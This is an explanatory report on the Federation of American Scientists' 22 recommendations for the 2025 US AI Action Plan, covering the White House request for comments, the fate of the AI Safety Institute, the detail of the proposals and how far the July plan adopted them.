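# The Federation of American Scientists' submission to the 2025 US AI Action Plan

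## How the White House came to ask for proposals, January to March 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for a national plan on artificial intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonpartisan, nonprofit science policy think tank in Washington, sent 22 recommendations in March. It took most of them from memos by its Day One Project, which helps outside experts turn ideas into short proposals for specific government agencies. The White House published the finished plan, "America's AI Action Plan", on 23 July.

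### From Biden's order to Trump's

Until January 2025, the main instrument of federal AI policy was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it just as easily. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) began by citing AI's "promise and peril" and assigned tasks to more than twenty agencies, with deadlines of 30 to 365 days. Most of the tasks concerned the government's own conduct. But private developers of "dual-use foundation models" also had to submit reports, according to a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. These are large general-purpose models that could be used in seriously dangerous ways.

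Much of the technical work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Brownstein, another firm, says NIST's tasks included creating guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. That order revoked 78 Biden orders and memoranda, according to the White House's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Trump's letter to the Speaker of the House, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms the 20 January date, although some accounts attribute the revocation to the AI order he signed three days later.

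The later order, Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, set a new goal without setting out new policies for reaching it. Trump made it US policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and people's wellbeing (Federal Register, 2025). He gave his assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan to achieve this. The same three officials were to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that hindered the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

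So the administration had a one-sentence objective, a deadline in late July and a great deal of blank paper.

### The request for information

On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and led the work on the plan, issued a request for information (RFI) through the National Science Foundation. An RFI is a notice in which a US agency asks the public for views before it settles a policy. The Senate had not yet confirmed Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice for OSTP director.

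The notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), invited comment on any relevant topic and named about twenty. Chips, data centres and energy came first. Later topics included open-source development, cybersecurity, technical and safety standards, research and development, the workforce, intellectual property, procurement and export controls. The list also included "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs", which overlaps with interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Such research is needed because a modern AI model learns its behaviour as billions of numbers and nobody writes the rules it follows, so even its developers cannot simply look up why it gave a particular answer.

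Comments had to arrive by 11:59 p.m. on 15 March, 37 days after the request was published. Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages, in 12-point type or larger. OSTP encouraged respondents to suggest concrete policy actions. Every response had to include a statement approving its public release and allowing its contents to be "reused by the government in developing the AI Action Plan" and related documents "without attribution".

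That last condition makes a proposal's influence harder to trace. OSTP could use an idea, or a whole paragraph, from a comment without crediting its author. Officials may therefore have used FAS's work even if a later document does not name FAS, though a resemblance between the two texts would not prove that they did.

### Vance in Paris, and an uncertain Safety Institute

On 11 February, five days after the RFI appeared, Vice President JD Vance told foreign leaders what sort of plan the administration had in mind. He was speaking at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to an earlier summit on AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry as it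 was taking off, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would keep to a "pro-worker growth path". He added that the coming action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

Newspapers picked up Vance's blunter line that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but "by building", from power plants to chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic opinion piece, recorded his caveat that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". OSTP had also included risks and safety standards in the RFI's list of topics. Still, a think tank that wanted the government to test AI systems more thoroughly had good reason to present testing as a help to American industry.

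The office with the most to lose was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small body inside NIST that the Biden administration had set up after the 2023 order. It mainly evaluated AI models, using structured tests of what a model can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it could enable. An evaluator might, for example, ask a model a long series of questions about handling dangerous pathogens and compare its answers with those of trained biologists. AISI could not license or block a model, and it depended on companies' cooperation. In August 2024 it announced agreements with two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements would give it access to the companies' major new models before and after release.

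AISI remained in place after Trump revoked the Biden order, but its future soon looked doubtful. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February, as Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported. Its staff were not invited to the Paris summit, and Axios (2025) wrote that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissal of probationary employees, mostly people new to their posts. On 20 February, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff were about to lose their jobs, and judged AISI to be "effectively done for".

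The actual cuts were much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, 42 of them from the offices that run federal subsidies for chip manufacturing. According to Axios (2025), none were technical staff. AISI survived, and it kept its name until June. But in mid-March nobody outside the administration could have known how long it would last, so anyone who proposed new duties for it was also, in effect, arguing for keeping it.

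### Who answered, and what they wanted

Tech Brew (2025) gave an early figure of nearly 9,000 comments and noted that Paul McCartney, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had each written or co-signed one. The final count was 10,068. NITRD (2025), the federal coordination office that had collected the comments for OSTP, posted them on 24 April.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations from every comment and published the results in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). It attributed 9,313 comments, about 93%, to individuals. Around 95% of these concerned AI and copyright, with many addressing the effects on artists, and more than 90% were extremely short and had no policy substance. The 755 comments not attributed to individuals match the number that the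 privacy professionals' association IAPP ascribed to organisations and academics in its own analysis. IFP then narrowed its list to 721 organisations whose comments were most likely to contain substantive ideas.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) classified the comments differently in a Harvard working paper, *The People Have Spoken*. They had a language model sort the comments, then corrected some of its mistakes by hand. They counted 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", a category that included individuals, universities, trade associations and even banks. They discarded only 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague, whereas IFP's percentages imply that it found more than 8,000 to be without substance. The gap seems to reflect different standards more than different facts, since one angry sentence about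 stolen artwork is an opinion on AI policy but gives an official little to carry out.

The organisations' demands were more practical. IFP published counts of recommendations on eight topics close to its own interests, and a single recommendation could count under more than one topic.

| Topic | Recommendations | A typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | Faster permits for the power supply that AI needs |
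| Security | 721 | Research on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Talent and education | 662 | Retraining for displaced workers |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | Standard risk tests, incident reporting and interpretability research |
| Government procurement | 476 | Quicker security approval of AI products for federal use |
| Basic science | 462 | More federal money for fundamental AI research |
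| Export controls | 194 | A larger budget for the office that enforces them |
| Open-source AI | 156 | Funding for open models |

Companies and civic groups disagreed about regulation. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked for federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws. In Carvão and colleagues' reading, civil society groups put more weight on accountability and civil liberties and tended to welcome experiments by the states.

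Support for keeping AISI was broader than the mood in Washington might have suggested. Just Security, an online forum, compared prominent submissions and found that Anthropic asked the government to keep the institute and establish it in statute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted to "preserve but refocus" it. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single point of contact between AI companies and the government. NIST was popular too. IFP found that about 8% of the recommendations that named a responsible body named NIST or AISI.

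Several organisations also wanted the government to open up or improve its data. Data that has been cleaned, documented and formatted so that developers can train AI models on it is usually called AI-ready. An agency can have decades of measurements but little AI-ready data if its records are scanned files or nobody noted which units the instruments used. The Center for Data Innovation went further and proposed a National Data Foundation to pay for such work.

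With several hundred organisations writing at once, many of them on the same themes, few ideas in the pile belonged to one sender alone.

### FAS and its stock of memos

Scientists, some of them veterans of the Manhattan Project, founded FAS in 1945, and nuclear weapons were long its best-known subject. FAS started the Day One Project in 2019 to collect 100 science and technology proposals that the winner of the 2020 presidential election could act on from the first day in office.

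The method has changed little since. Someone outside government, such as a researcher, engineer or former official, sends in an idea of up to 350 words. If FAS staff accept it, they work through drafts with the author and put the author in touch with people who could help carry out the idea. FAS expects the drafting to take about 10 to 15 hours over a couple of months. FAS also runs training courses and topical "sprints". One sprint, on trust and fairness in AI, produced ten memos, according to *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*, published by FAS.

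FAS's memo format is distinctive because authors must name a "customer" for the idea, meaning the official or agency able to act on it. They must also say which steps that customer should take and why the moment is right. FAS does not ask for a cost estimate in its published list of questions. FAS's *Day One Project* gives the length of a memo as two to three pages and under 1,000 words, but several memos on the same page have listed reading times of ten or twelve minutes and must run well past that.

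FAS credits the project with inspiring more than $2.6 billion in federal investment, eight federal initiatives and four executive actions, though these are its own figures. Its leading example is a memo by Mike Stebbins and Geoff Ling that made the case for ARPA-H, a federal agency for ambitious health research. Congress has since given ARPA-H more than $2.5 billion, which would be nearly all of the investment total if FAS counts it. The memo came before the agency but did not necessarily lead to its creation. Still, officials do sometimes adopt proposals like those the project publishes.

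Before the 2024 election FAS repeated the exercise under the name Day One 2025. It asked for ideas that could appeal to both parties and would suit "a new or second-term administration", and it included AI in one of its priority areas. By then, 183 participants in its 18 training courses had produced 132 memos and recommendations in addition to the original batch. Just before the vote, the consultant's newsletter EntreWorks (2024) described a library of hundreds of memos and programme ideas. FAS added more during the transition, including one on child safety in the age of AI and one on research into distinguishing authentic images and recordings from fakes.

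When OSTP asked for concrete actions in February 2025, FAS already had proposals that named an agency and a next step, written without knowing which party would read them. It was also already corresponding with the new administration. As OMB prepared to revise its AI guidance, FAS wrote to urge it to keep the detailed rules for agencies' AI inventories, the public lists of where the government uses AI. FAS was still adding memos as the deadline approached. Its *Day One 2025* list includes one on responsible data sharing across government, dated 13 March, two days before the RFI closed.

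## What FAS proposed in March 2025

In its submission, *Securing American AI Leadership* (2025), FAS argued for safeguards in terms that suited the new administration. FAS reasoned that people will not use AI systems they distrust, so a government that wants the whole economy to adopt AI has to make sure the technology is safe and dependable. FAS noted that Trump's first administration had also seen the need for public trust.

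FAS grouped its 22 recommendations under four headings: innovation, adoption, security and trust, and existing government institutions. Most are one paragraph long, and sixteen link to a longer memo. Several of those memos were written for Congress in 2024, so FAS now had to work out how much of each idea a president could carry out without a new law.

| Heading | Proposal | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
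| Innovation | A national initiative on AI explainability | The president, then OSTP and several agencies |
| Innovation | AI and robotic laboratories to discover new materials | Energy Department |
| Innovation | AI-ready datasets for the life sciences | No agency named |
| Innovation | A nonprofit foundation to support NIST | NIST, then Congress |
| Innovation | A visa for founders of AI firms whose products have security uses | Congress, with help from Homeland Security and Commerce |
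| Adoption | An online platform to help agencies buy AI | General Services Administration |
| Adoption | A centre to help state and local governments buy and use AI | No agency named |
| Adoption | A corps of AI specialists in the health department | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) |
| Adoption | 100,000 more teaching graduates a year, with training in AI | OSTP |
| Adoption | Standard measurements and forecasts of AI's energy use | NIST and the Energy Department |
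| Trust (privacy) | Vetting of data brokers that sell to agencies | OMB and FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services |
| Trust (privacy) | Privacy-enhancing technologies for federal data sharing | NIST and OMB |
| Trust (privacy) | Standards for sharing health data | NIST |
| Trust (security) | An early warning system for AI-powered threats | The White House and an unnamed agency |
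| Trust (security) | A voluntary hub for AI incident reports | An agency such as NIST |
| Trust (security) | A safe harbour for independent researchers | OMB and the Justice Department |
| Trust (security) | Research on detecting AI-generated images, video and audio | NIST |
| Trust (security) | Tests for dangerous biological capabilities | Energy and Homeland Security |
| Institutions | Support for AISI | The White House |
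| Institutions | A permanent National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power and data | The White House and Congress |
| Institutions | Continued public inventories of government AI use | OMB |
| Institutions | A dedicated AI and computing laboratory | Energy Department |

NIST would have a part in eight of the 22 proposals, which is a lot of work for an agency whose staff had faced reports of dismissals the previous month.

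### An early warning system for dangerous capabilities

AI companies already test their most advanced models for abilities such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. But Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) pointed out in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety* that nobody had settled what should happen when a test finds such an ability. An independent researcher might post the discovery online, while a company might keep quiet for fear of leaking trade secrets or attracting regulators' attention. The memo condenses a longer report, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues' *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), and takes its model from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw often tell those who can fix it before they tell the public.

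Under the plan, whoever finds a dangerous capability reports it to a coordinator. The finder could be a company employee, an AISI evaluator, a contractor or an independent researcher. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends each one to the "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on it. Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, as the coordinator. They estimated that it would need $8 million a year, three quarters of it for 15 staff, to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They also wanted Congress to require reporting for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold they expected only a few companies to cross.

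Suppose testers at one of those companies find that an unreleased model is much better than its predecessor at answering questions about nuclear weapons. The company tells BIS which dangerous-capability tests it ran, the results, the precautions it has taken, and how much computing power it used and where. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which thieves could use to build a competing system. BIS judges how urgent the report is, removes any details that others do not need, and passes it to a working group on nuclear risks led by the Energy Department. If the group's specialists can confirm the finding, the company might restrict access to the model while the agencies prepare countermeasures. If hundreds or thousands of lives were at risk, the president and the National Security Council would take charge.

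In June 2024 BIS was an obvious choice because Biden's order already required developers to send it safety reports. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn that requirement, which was one reason to put it into law. If that failed, they suggested voluntary reports under contracts that limit how agencies may use and share the information. If the government could not create a coordinating office, an outside body such as MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federal research centres, could coordinate instead.

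By March 2025 Trump had revoked the order, which ended the reporting duty. FAS adapted the proposal. In the submission, "a government agency" acts as coordinator, developers "could confidentially report" what they find, and the White House directs agencies to form working groups. FAS left out the budget, the threshold and BIS's name. The system no longer depended on the lapsed rules, but it relied on companies choosing to report. A developer that expects a report to bring official scrutiny just before a product launch has an obvious reason to decide that its finding is not worth reporting.

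### Incident reports and protection for outside testers

In addition to the early warning system for abilities that nobody has misused yet, FAS wanted a record of what had already gone wrong. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a national hub, probably at NIST, where companies, researchers and the public could report AI failures, accidents and security breaches. Such databases exist internationally, but they mostly collect cases from the news and probably miss most incidents.

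The design borrows heavily from aviation. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the aviation regulator, so people do not have to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. NIST is similar in that it sets standards but does not enforce them. People who reported an incident could hide their names from everyone except the hub's staff. Those who let the hub share a redacted version of their report could get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports.

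Croxton and colleagues put the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. They based the lower figure on AISI's initial funding and the upper one on a compulsory cyber-incident programme that had received $73.9 million, but did not explain how they got from that amount to $25 million.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, had backed a related bill in *Pass the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). The foundation wanted AISI to work with other countries on a common standard for naming and reporting AI vulnerabilities.

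Because the hub was voluntary from the start, FAS could carry it over to the submission almost unchanged. But the memo's definition of an incident also covers dangerous capabilities, so a company with an alarming test result could send it to either the hub or the early warning system. FAS did not explain how the company should choose between them.

An AI company's terms of service may forbid outside researchers to test whether users can get its chatbot to do something harmful, and the company can ban or sue those who try. FAS wanted a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers or cut off their accounts for testing a system in good faith. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

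FAS changed this proposal more than most. In the memo behind it, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre had asked Congress to expand a programme that the Defense Department already had to set up, so that it would pay people for finding unsafe behaviour in the department's AI models as well as security flaws. They had also asked Congress to add protection for AI research to a pending bill on social media platforms. The submission instead relied on powers the executive branch already had. OMB could tell agencies to put safe-harbour clauses in their contracts for generative AI, and the Justice Department could clarify that good-faith testing does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

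The contract clauses look stronger than the Justice Department guidance, since a company that wants federal business would have to agree to them. The guidance would restrain prosecutors, but it would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing them. But companies that do not sell to the government could ignore the clauses.

### Would safeguards slow AI down?

Alliance for the Future, a group that favours lighter rules, took a different view from FAS in its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), sent to OSTP on 14 March. It argued that the country had to accelerate AI development and that "permissionless" development was key to the economy and national security. In technology policy, "permissionless" usually means that people can build and release things without first asking officials. Applied to FAS's proposals, this argument implies that every report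 and audited test takes time away from building, and that a voluntary scheme could become mandatory.

FAS replied that "accidents or misuse risk undermining public trust and slowing adoption". The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the line in *Improve privacy standards to fuel AI adoption, US scientists tell government*. It said the advice "largely goes against" the administration's more relaxed approach, but thought industry would like some of it, such as the foundation for NIST.

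Kraprayoon and colleagues had answered the complaint about burdens more directly. Their plan would require reports only from a few large companies that could afford them, and it would not restrict how any company did business.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The submission would not require developers to seek approval before releasing a model, so the objection to permissions hardly applies to it. The objection to paperwork applies more to the compulsory reports in the 2024 memo than to what FAS sent the White House. FAS's claim about trust and adoption is plausible but unsupported. The submission gave no example of an accident that had slowed the adoption of AI, and no estimate of how much trust its measures would restore.

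### Money for NIST and a future for AISI

FAS had been seeking more money for NIST for some time. In April 2024, it and four other organisations led a letter, signed by more than 80 groups, urging Congress to fund the agency's budget request, including its work on AISI (FAS, 2024). NIST's core programmes lost almost $100 million in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Tech Policy Press' *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support Its Role*.

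*A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*, a memo by Alex Srdanovic of FAS, suggested that Congress authorise an independent nonprofit to raise private money, outside the annual budget, and spend it in support of NIST's work. The foundation could pay fellows enough to compete with AI companies for talent, commission quick evaluations of new models, or run large prize competitions without the usual procurement rules.

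Other agencies already have such foundations. The one that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has raised $2.2 billion since 1995. Congress authorised the Energy Department's Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation in 2022, and the foundation got its first board in May 2024. FAS took the energy foundation as its model and proposed that the administration first direct NIST to study the idea, just as an earlier study had helped lead to the energy foundation. Congress could then use the findings to write the law.

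Srdanovic's memo acknowledges that private funding can create conflicts of interest. The National Football League allegedly tried to influence the choice of researchers for a brain injury study it was funding through the National Institutes of Health's foundation. Coca-Cola gave the CDC's foundation money for research on obesity and diet. Under the memo's proposal, donors would therefore have no say in how projects are run, would have to disclose their interests and could not give anonymously. Srdanovic expected much of the money to come from philanthropies. But AI companies would be natural donors to a foundation that pays for tests of AI models, and barring them from choosing projects would not remove the suspicion that the foundation had treated its donors leniently.

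FAS asked for less on AISI's behalf, proposing no budget and no new powers. It praised the institute's staff, benchmarks and security tests, argued that strong standards would help American models sell abroad, and said the Action Plan should make the institute a pillar of AI policy. In February, when AISI seemed about to lose much of its staff, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy had told Fortune that the savings from the cuts "would be trivial" and the harm to national security "immense".

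### Data that agencies buy, share and create

Federal agencies buy large amounts of personal information from data brokers, including location records from phone apps. FAS proposed vetting the brokers before agencies buy from them. It had described the method in an earlier comment to OMB, *Public Comment on Executive Branch Agency Handling of CAI containing PII* (commercially available information containing personally identifiable information). A broker would have to disclose where its data came from, whether the people it described had agreed to its sale, whether they could have it deleted, and how the broker protected it. The broker would also have to explain how it had removed names and other identifying details, because AI systems can sometimes work out who an anonymous record describes.

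FedRAMP would check the answers, much as it already vets cloud services. But its rules exclude "widely available services that provide commercially available information" if they do not collect federal information. The director of FedRAMP can make exceptions with OMB's approval, so the proposal could work only if OMB agreed.

FAS recommended privacy-enhancing technologies for data that agencies share with one another or the public. One example is differential privacy, which adds small random errors to published statistics so that nobody can use them to learn much about any one person, while the overall patterns remain. The Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Responsible Data Sharing Capacity throughout Government*, proposed that NIST write a step-by-step guide to choosing such tools and that OMB require agencies to consult it whenever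 they share data. Agencies could decline to use the tools, but they would have to record why.

The same memo called for a "Responsible Data Sharing Corps" of experts whom agencies could borrow. It placed the corps in the United States DOGE Service, the new name for the US Digital Service, where FAS's earlier comment had also placed it.

Hospitals produce huge amounts of health data, but researchers have to build a separate connection to each health system, and hospitals fear legal trouble because no clear guidelines explain how thoroughly they must disguise patients' identities. Technical standards for file formats and medical categories already exist, so the FAS memo *Establish Data-Sharing Standards for the Development of AI Models in Healthcare* focused on the missing rules about who may use the data and for what purpose. It estimated that NIST could write these rules in about 24 months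 for $5 million.

Britain, Australia and Finland already had national arrangements for giving researchers secure access. But a NIST standard would not by itself require an American hospital to share anything. The memo called for HHS to accept the new standards as a way to comply with health privacy law, and suggested that NIH could make their use a condition of its grants.

Other datasets do not exist yet. AlphaFold2, the first AI model to predict the shapes of proteins about as accurately as experiments can, was trained on a public archive of more than 200,000 experimental results that took scientists 50 years to build. In *Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects*, DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly (2025) wanted the next such dataset to be built in less time.

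Under the proposal, experts from several fields would first choose a dataset and agree on quality standards. They would then develop a reliable way to collect the data and pass the method to certified automated laboratories. Researchers could request measurements from those laboratories at a subsidised price, and the results would go into a permanent public database. Grants of $1 million to $5 million would cover planning, and grants of $10 million to $50 million would cover data collection. Scientists could keep some results private for a year or two while they applied for patents, and the database's hosts could refuse access to some users if the data posed a biological risk.

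In the submission FAS reduced all this to one paragraph, with no grant sizes and no agency in charge.

### Explaining models and testing them for biological risks

FAS's first recommendation, one of its longest, was for a "National Initiative for AI Explainability" to map the inner workings of advanced models. It had no supporting memo at the time, as FAS did not publish its main memo on interpretability until 10 June. FAS described mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular parts of its internal machinery, as promising but immature.

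FAS compared its proposed initiative to the Human Genome Project, in which many laboratories divided up one enormous task. The president would launch the initiative by executive order, and OSTP would coordinate it. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would lead the research, having run a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. NIST would develop ways to measure how well an explanation works, the National Science Foundation would fund academics, and the Energy Department would supply computing power. AI companies would contribute money and give researchers access to their models.

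FAS wanted open datasets and "common tasks", meaning shared problems on which research teams compete and can compare results. It asked for several years of funding but gave no figure. The genome comparison makes the plan's goal seem a little better defined than it is. Geneticists knew roughly how long the genome was and could tell when they had finished, while nobody has a comparable way to tell when an AI model has been fully explained.

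On biosecurity, FAS recommended that the Energy and Homeland Security departments jointly run a programme to test AI research tools for dangerous biological capabilities. A model that helps design vaccines might also help identify the mutations that let a virus evade them. The programme would write specialised tests, run them in a protected setting at the Energy Department and give the results to intelligence analysts. FAS did not ask for synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are.

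### AI inside the government

The remaining proposals aimed to help the government use and keep track of AI. An AI corps at the Department of Health and Human Services, modelled on one at Homeland Security, would place specialists in the department's ten agencies. An online platform would give officials up-to-date guidance on buying AI, and a new federal centre would give state and local governments similar help. To prepare the power grid for AI, FAS wanted developers to report their energy use voluntarily, so that forecasters could rely less on widely varying guesses.

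FAS's most immediate concern was federal agencies' AI inventories. It wanted OMB to keep the fuller 2024 instructions for them, which came from the Biden administration, and to give agencies enough resources to follow those instructions. Congress had written the inventories into a defence act, so OMB could not simply abolish them, but it could ask agencies for much less detail. FAS had already made this request in a letter to OMB and OSTP, which it released on 6 March with the signatures of sixteen other organisations. In its announcement of the letter, FAS (2025) presented the inventories as a commitment of Trump's first administration.

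## Which proposals appeared in the July 2025 plan

The Action Plan was published more than four months after the RFI's deadline. In that time, the Commerce Department changed AISI's name and duties, and FAS published two more memos on AI research. The memos resemble parts of the plan, but they came out almost three months after FAS's submission and were not part of it.

### AISI becomes CAISI

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although AISI had no power to limit anyone.

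CAISI would continue much of the old work. It would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also write security guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, and work on tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

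CAISI would also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and search the adversaries' systems for backdoors, hidden features that an attacker can trigger. On behalf of the United States, it would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and work for American dominance of international standards. FAS had argued that strong standards would help American models sell abroad, but it had not asked AISI to oppose other governments' rules.

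The Commerce Department also made CAISI the "primary point of contact" in the government for industry on testing and joint research. FAS had not asked for this, but OpenAI had requested something very similar in March.

### Two FAS memos from June

Both memos appeared on 10 June, and both came from fellows on a six-month, part-time FAS programme in AI safety policy.

In the first, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the writer worried about timing. AI companies thought they might need five to ten years to understand their models' internal workings reliably, while some forecasters expected human-level AI as early as 2027. The memo has three recommendations:

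- The government should make interpretability a "strategic priority" in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research. OMB could then tell agencies to match their budget requests to it, and Congress could fund grants and prizes.
- Agencies such as DARPA and CAISI should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Together they would attack systems intended for high-stakes uses, then try to repair the weaknesses they found.
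- Agencies buying AI for such uses should favour models that people can interpret, by counting poor understanding of a model as part of its cost.

The writer conceded that ranking models by how interpretable they are was still difficult, so agencies could not have applied the third recommendation soon.

Jam Kraprayoon, who had co-written the early warning memo, also wrote the second, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025). It proposed more research on why models develop unexpected abilities, how to protect AI hardware and model weights, and what happens when many AI agents (programs that act on their own) interact.

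First, OSTP and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would list these problems as priorities in the strategic plan and in "the forthcoming AI Action Plan". Second, DARPA and NSF would lead a consortium in which companies shared models and computing credits in return for rights in the results. Third, a fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including grants, would support young researchers and recruit others to award small grants quickly. Kraprayoon thought a pilot could start with $5 million to $10 million from existing budgets.

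Kraprayoon also cited a poll in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI. The submission included no such figure. The poll supports FAS's premise that trust is low, but it does not show that distrust keeps people from using AI.

The fellows' June memos mentioned the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which FAS had not done in March. Six weeks later, the White House made interpretability a priority for the Strategic Plan. Any credit FAS deserves for that passage belongs to the June memos, though the White House may have decided before it saw them.

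### The submission and the plan side by side

The White House grouped the plan's recommendations under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The introduction repeats Vance's warning in Paris about onerous regulation. The think tank CNAS (2025) reproduced the introduction with notes.

The table compares the submission with the wording in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the plan. "Present in substance" means the White House adopted the main action FAS proposed, even if it changed the details. "Present in part" means it adopted one element of the proposal or pursued the same aim by other means. Several of these judgments were close. The last row covers a document that FAS wanted to build on, which is not one of the 22 proposals.

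| FAS proposal | Nearest provision in the Action Plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| National initiative on AI explainability | A DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness | Present in substance |
| AI and robotic laboratories for new materials | Automated laboratories for several sciences, including materials | Present in substance |
| Online platform to help agencies buy AI | An "AI procurement toolbox" at the General Services Administration | Present in substance |
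| Support for AISI | A part for CAISI in 16 different actions | Present in substance |
| AI-ready datasets for the life sciences | Quality standards for scientific data, and a possible genome programme | Present in part |
| Corps of AI specialists at HHS | Temporary exchanges of AI staff between agencies | Present in part |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies for federal data | Secure computing environments for restricted data | Present in part |
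| Early warning system for AI-powered threats | Model tests and a centre for sharing threat information | Present in part |
| Voluntary hub for incident reports | AI in the government's plans for responding to cyber incidents | Present in part |
| Research on detecting AI-generated media | A possible NIST guideline and benchmark for forensic evidence | Present in part |
| Tests for dangerous biological capabilities | Tests of leading models for biological and other risks | Present in part |
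| Permanent National AI Research Resource | Groundwork for "lean and sustainable" operations | Present in part |
| Fuller public inventories of government AI use | A catalogue for agencies, based on the existing inventory | Present in part |
| Foundation to support NIST | None | Absent |
| Visa for founders of AI firms | None | Absent |
| Centre to help state and local governments use AI | None | Absent |
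| 100,000 more teaching graduates a year | AI skills in existing education funding, but no such expansion | Absent |
| Standard measurements of AI's energy use | A larger power grid, but no such measurements | Absent |
| Vetting of data brokers | None | Absent |
| Standards for sharing health data | Standards for AI systems in healthcare, but not for patient data | Absent |
| Safe harbour for researchers | None | Absent |
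| Energy Department AI and computing laboratory | None | Absent |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as a basis for advice to states | Removal of several subjects from the framework | Contrary |

That makes four proposals present in substance, nine in part and nine absent.

The White House also accepted some of FAS's reasoning. It blamed slow adoption in sectors such as healthcare partly on "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" and on unclear standards for managing risk, which is close to the submission's central argument. But it proposed a "try-first" culture in response, with sites where companies could quickly test AI tools and share the results, while FAS had relied more on incident reports, outside testing and privacy rules.

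### Testing and interpretability

FAS had asked the White House to make AISI central to AI policy, and the plan more or less did so under the centre's new name, CAISI. CAISI would lead tests of advanced American models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It would also examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, a task FAS had not suggested.

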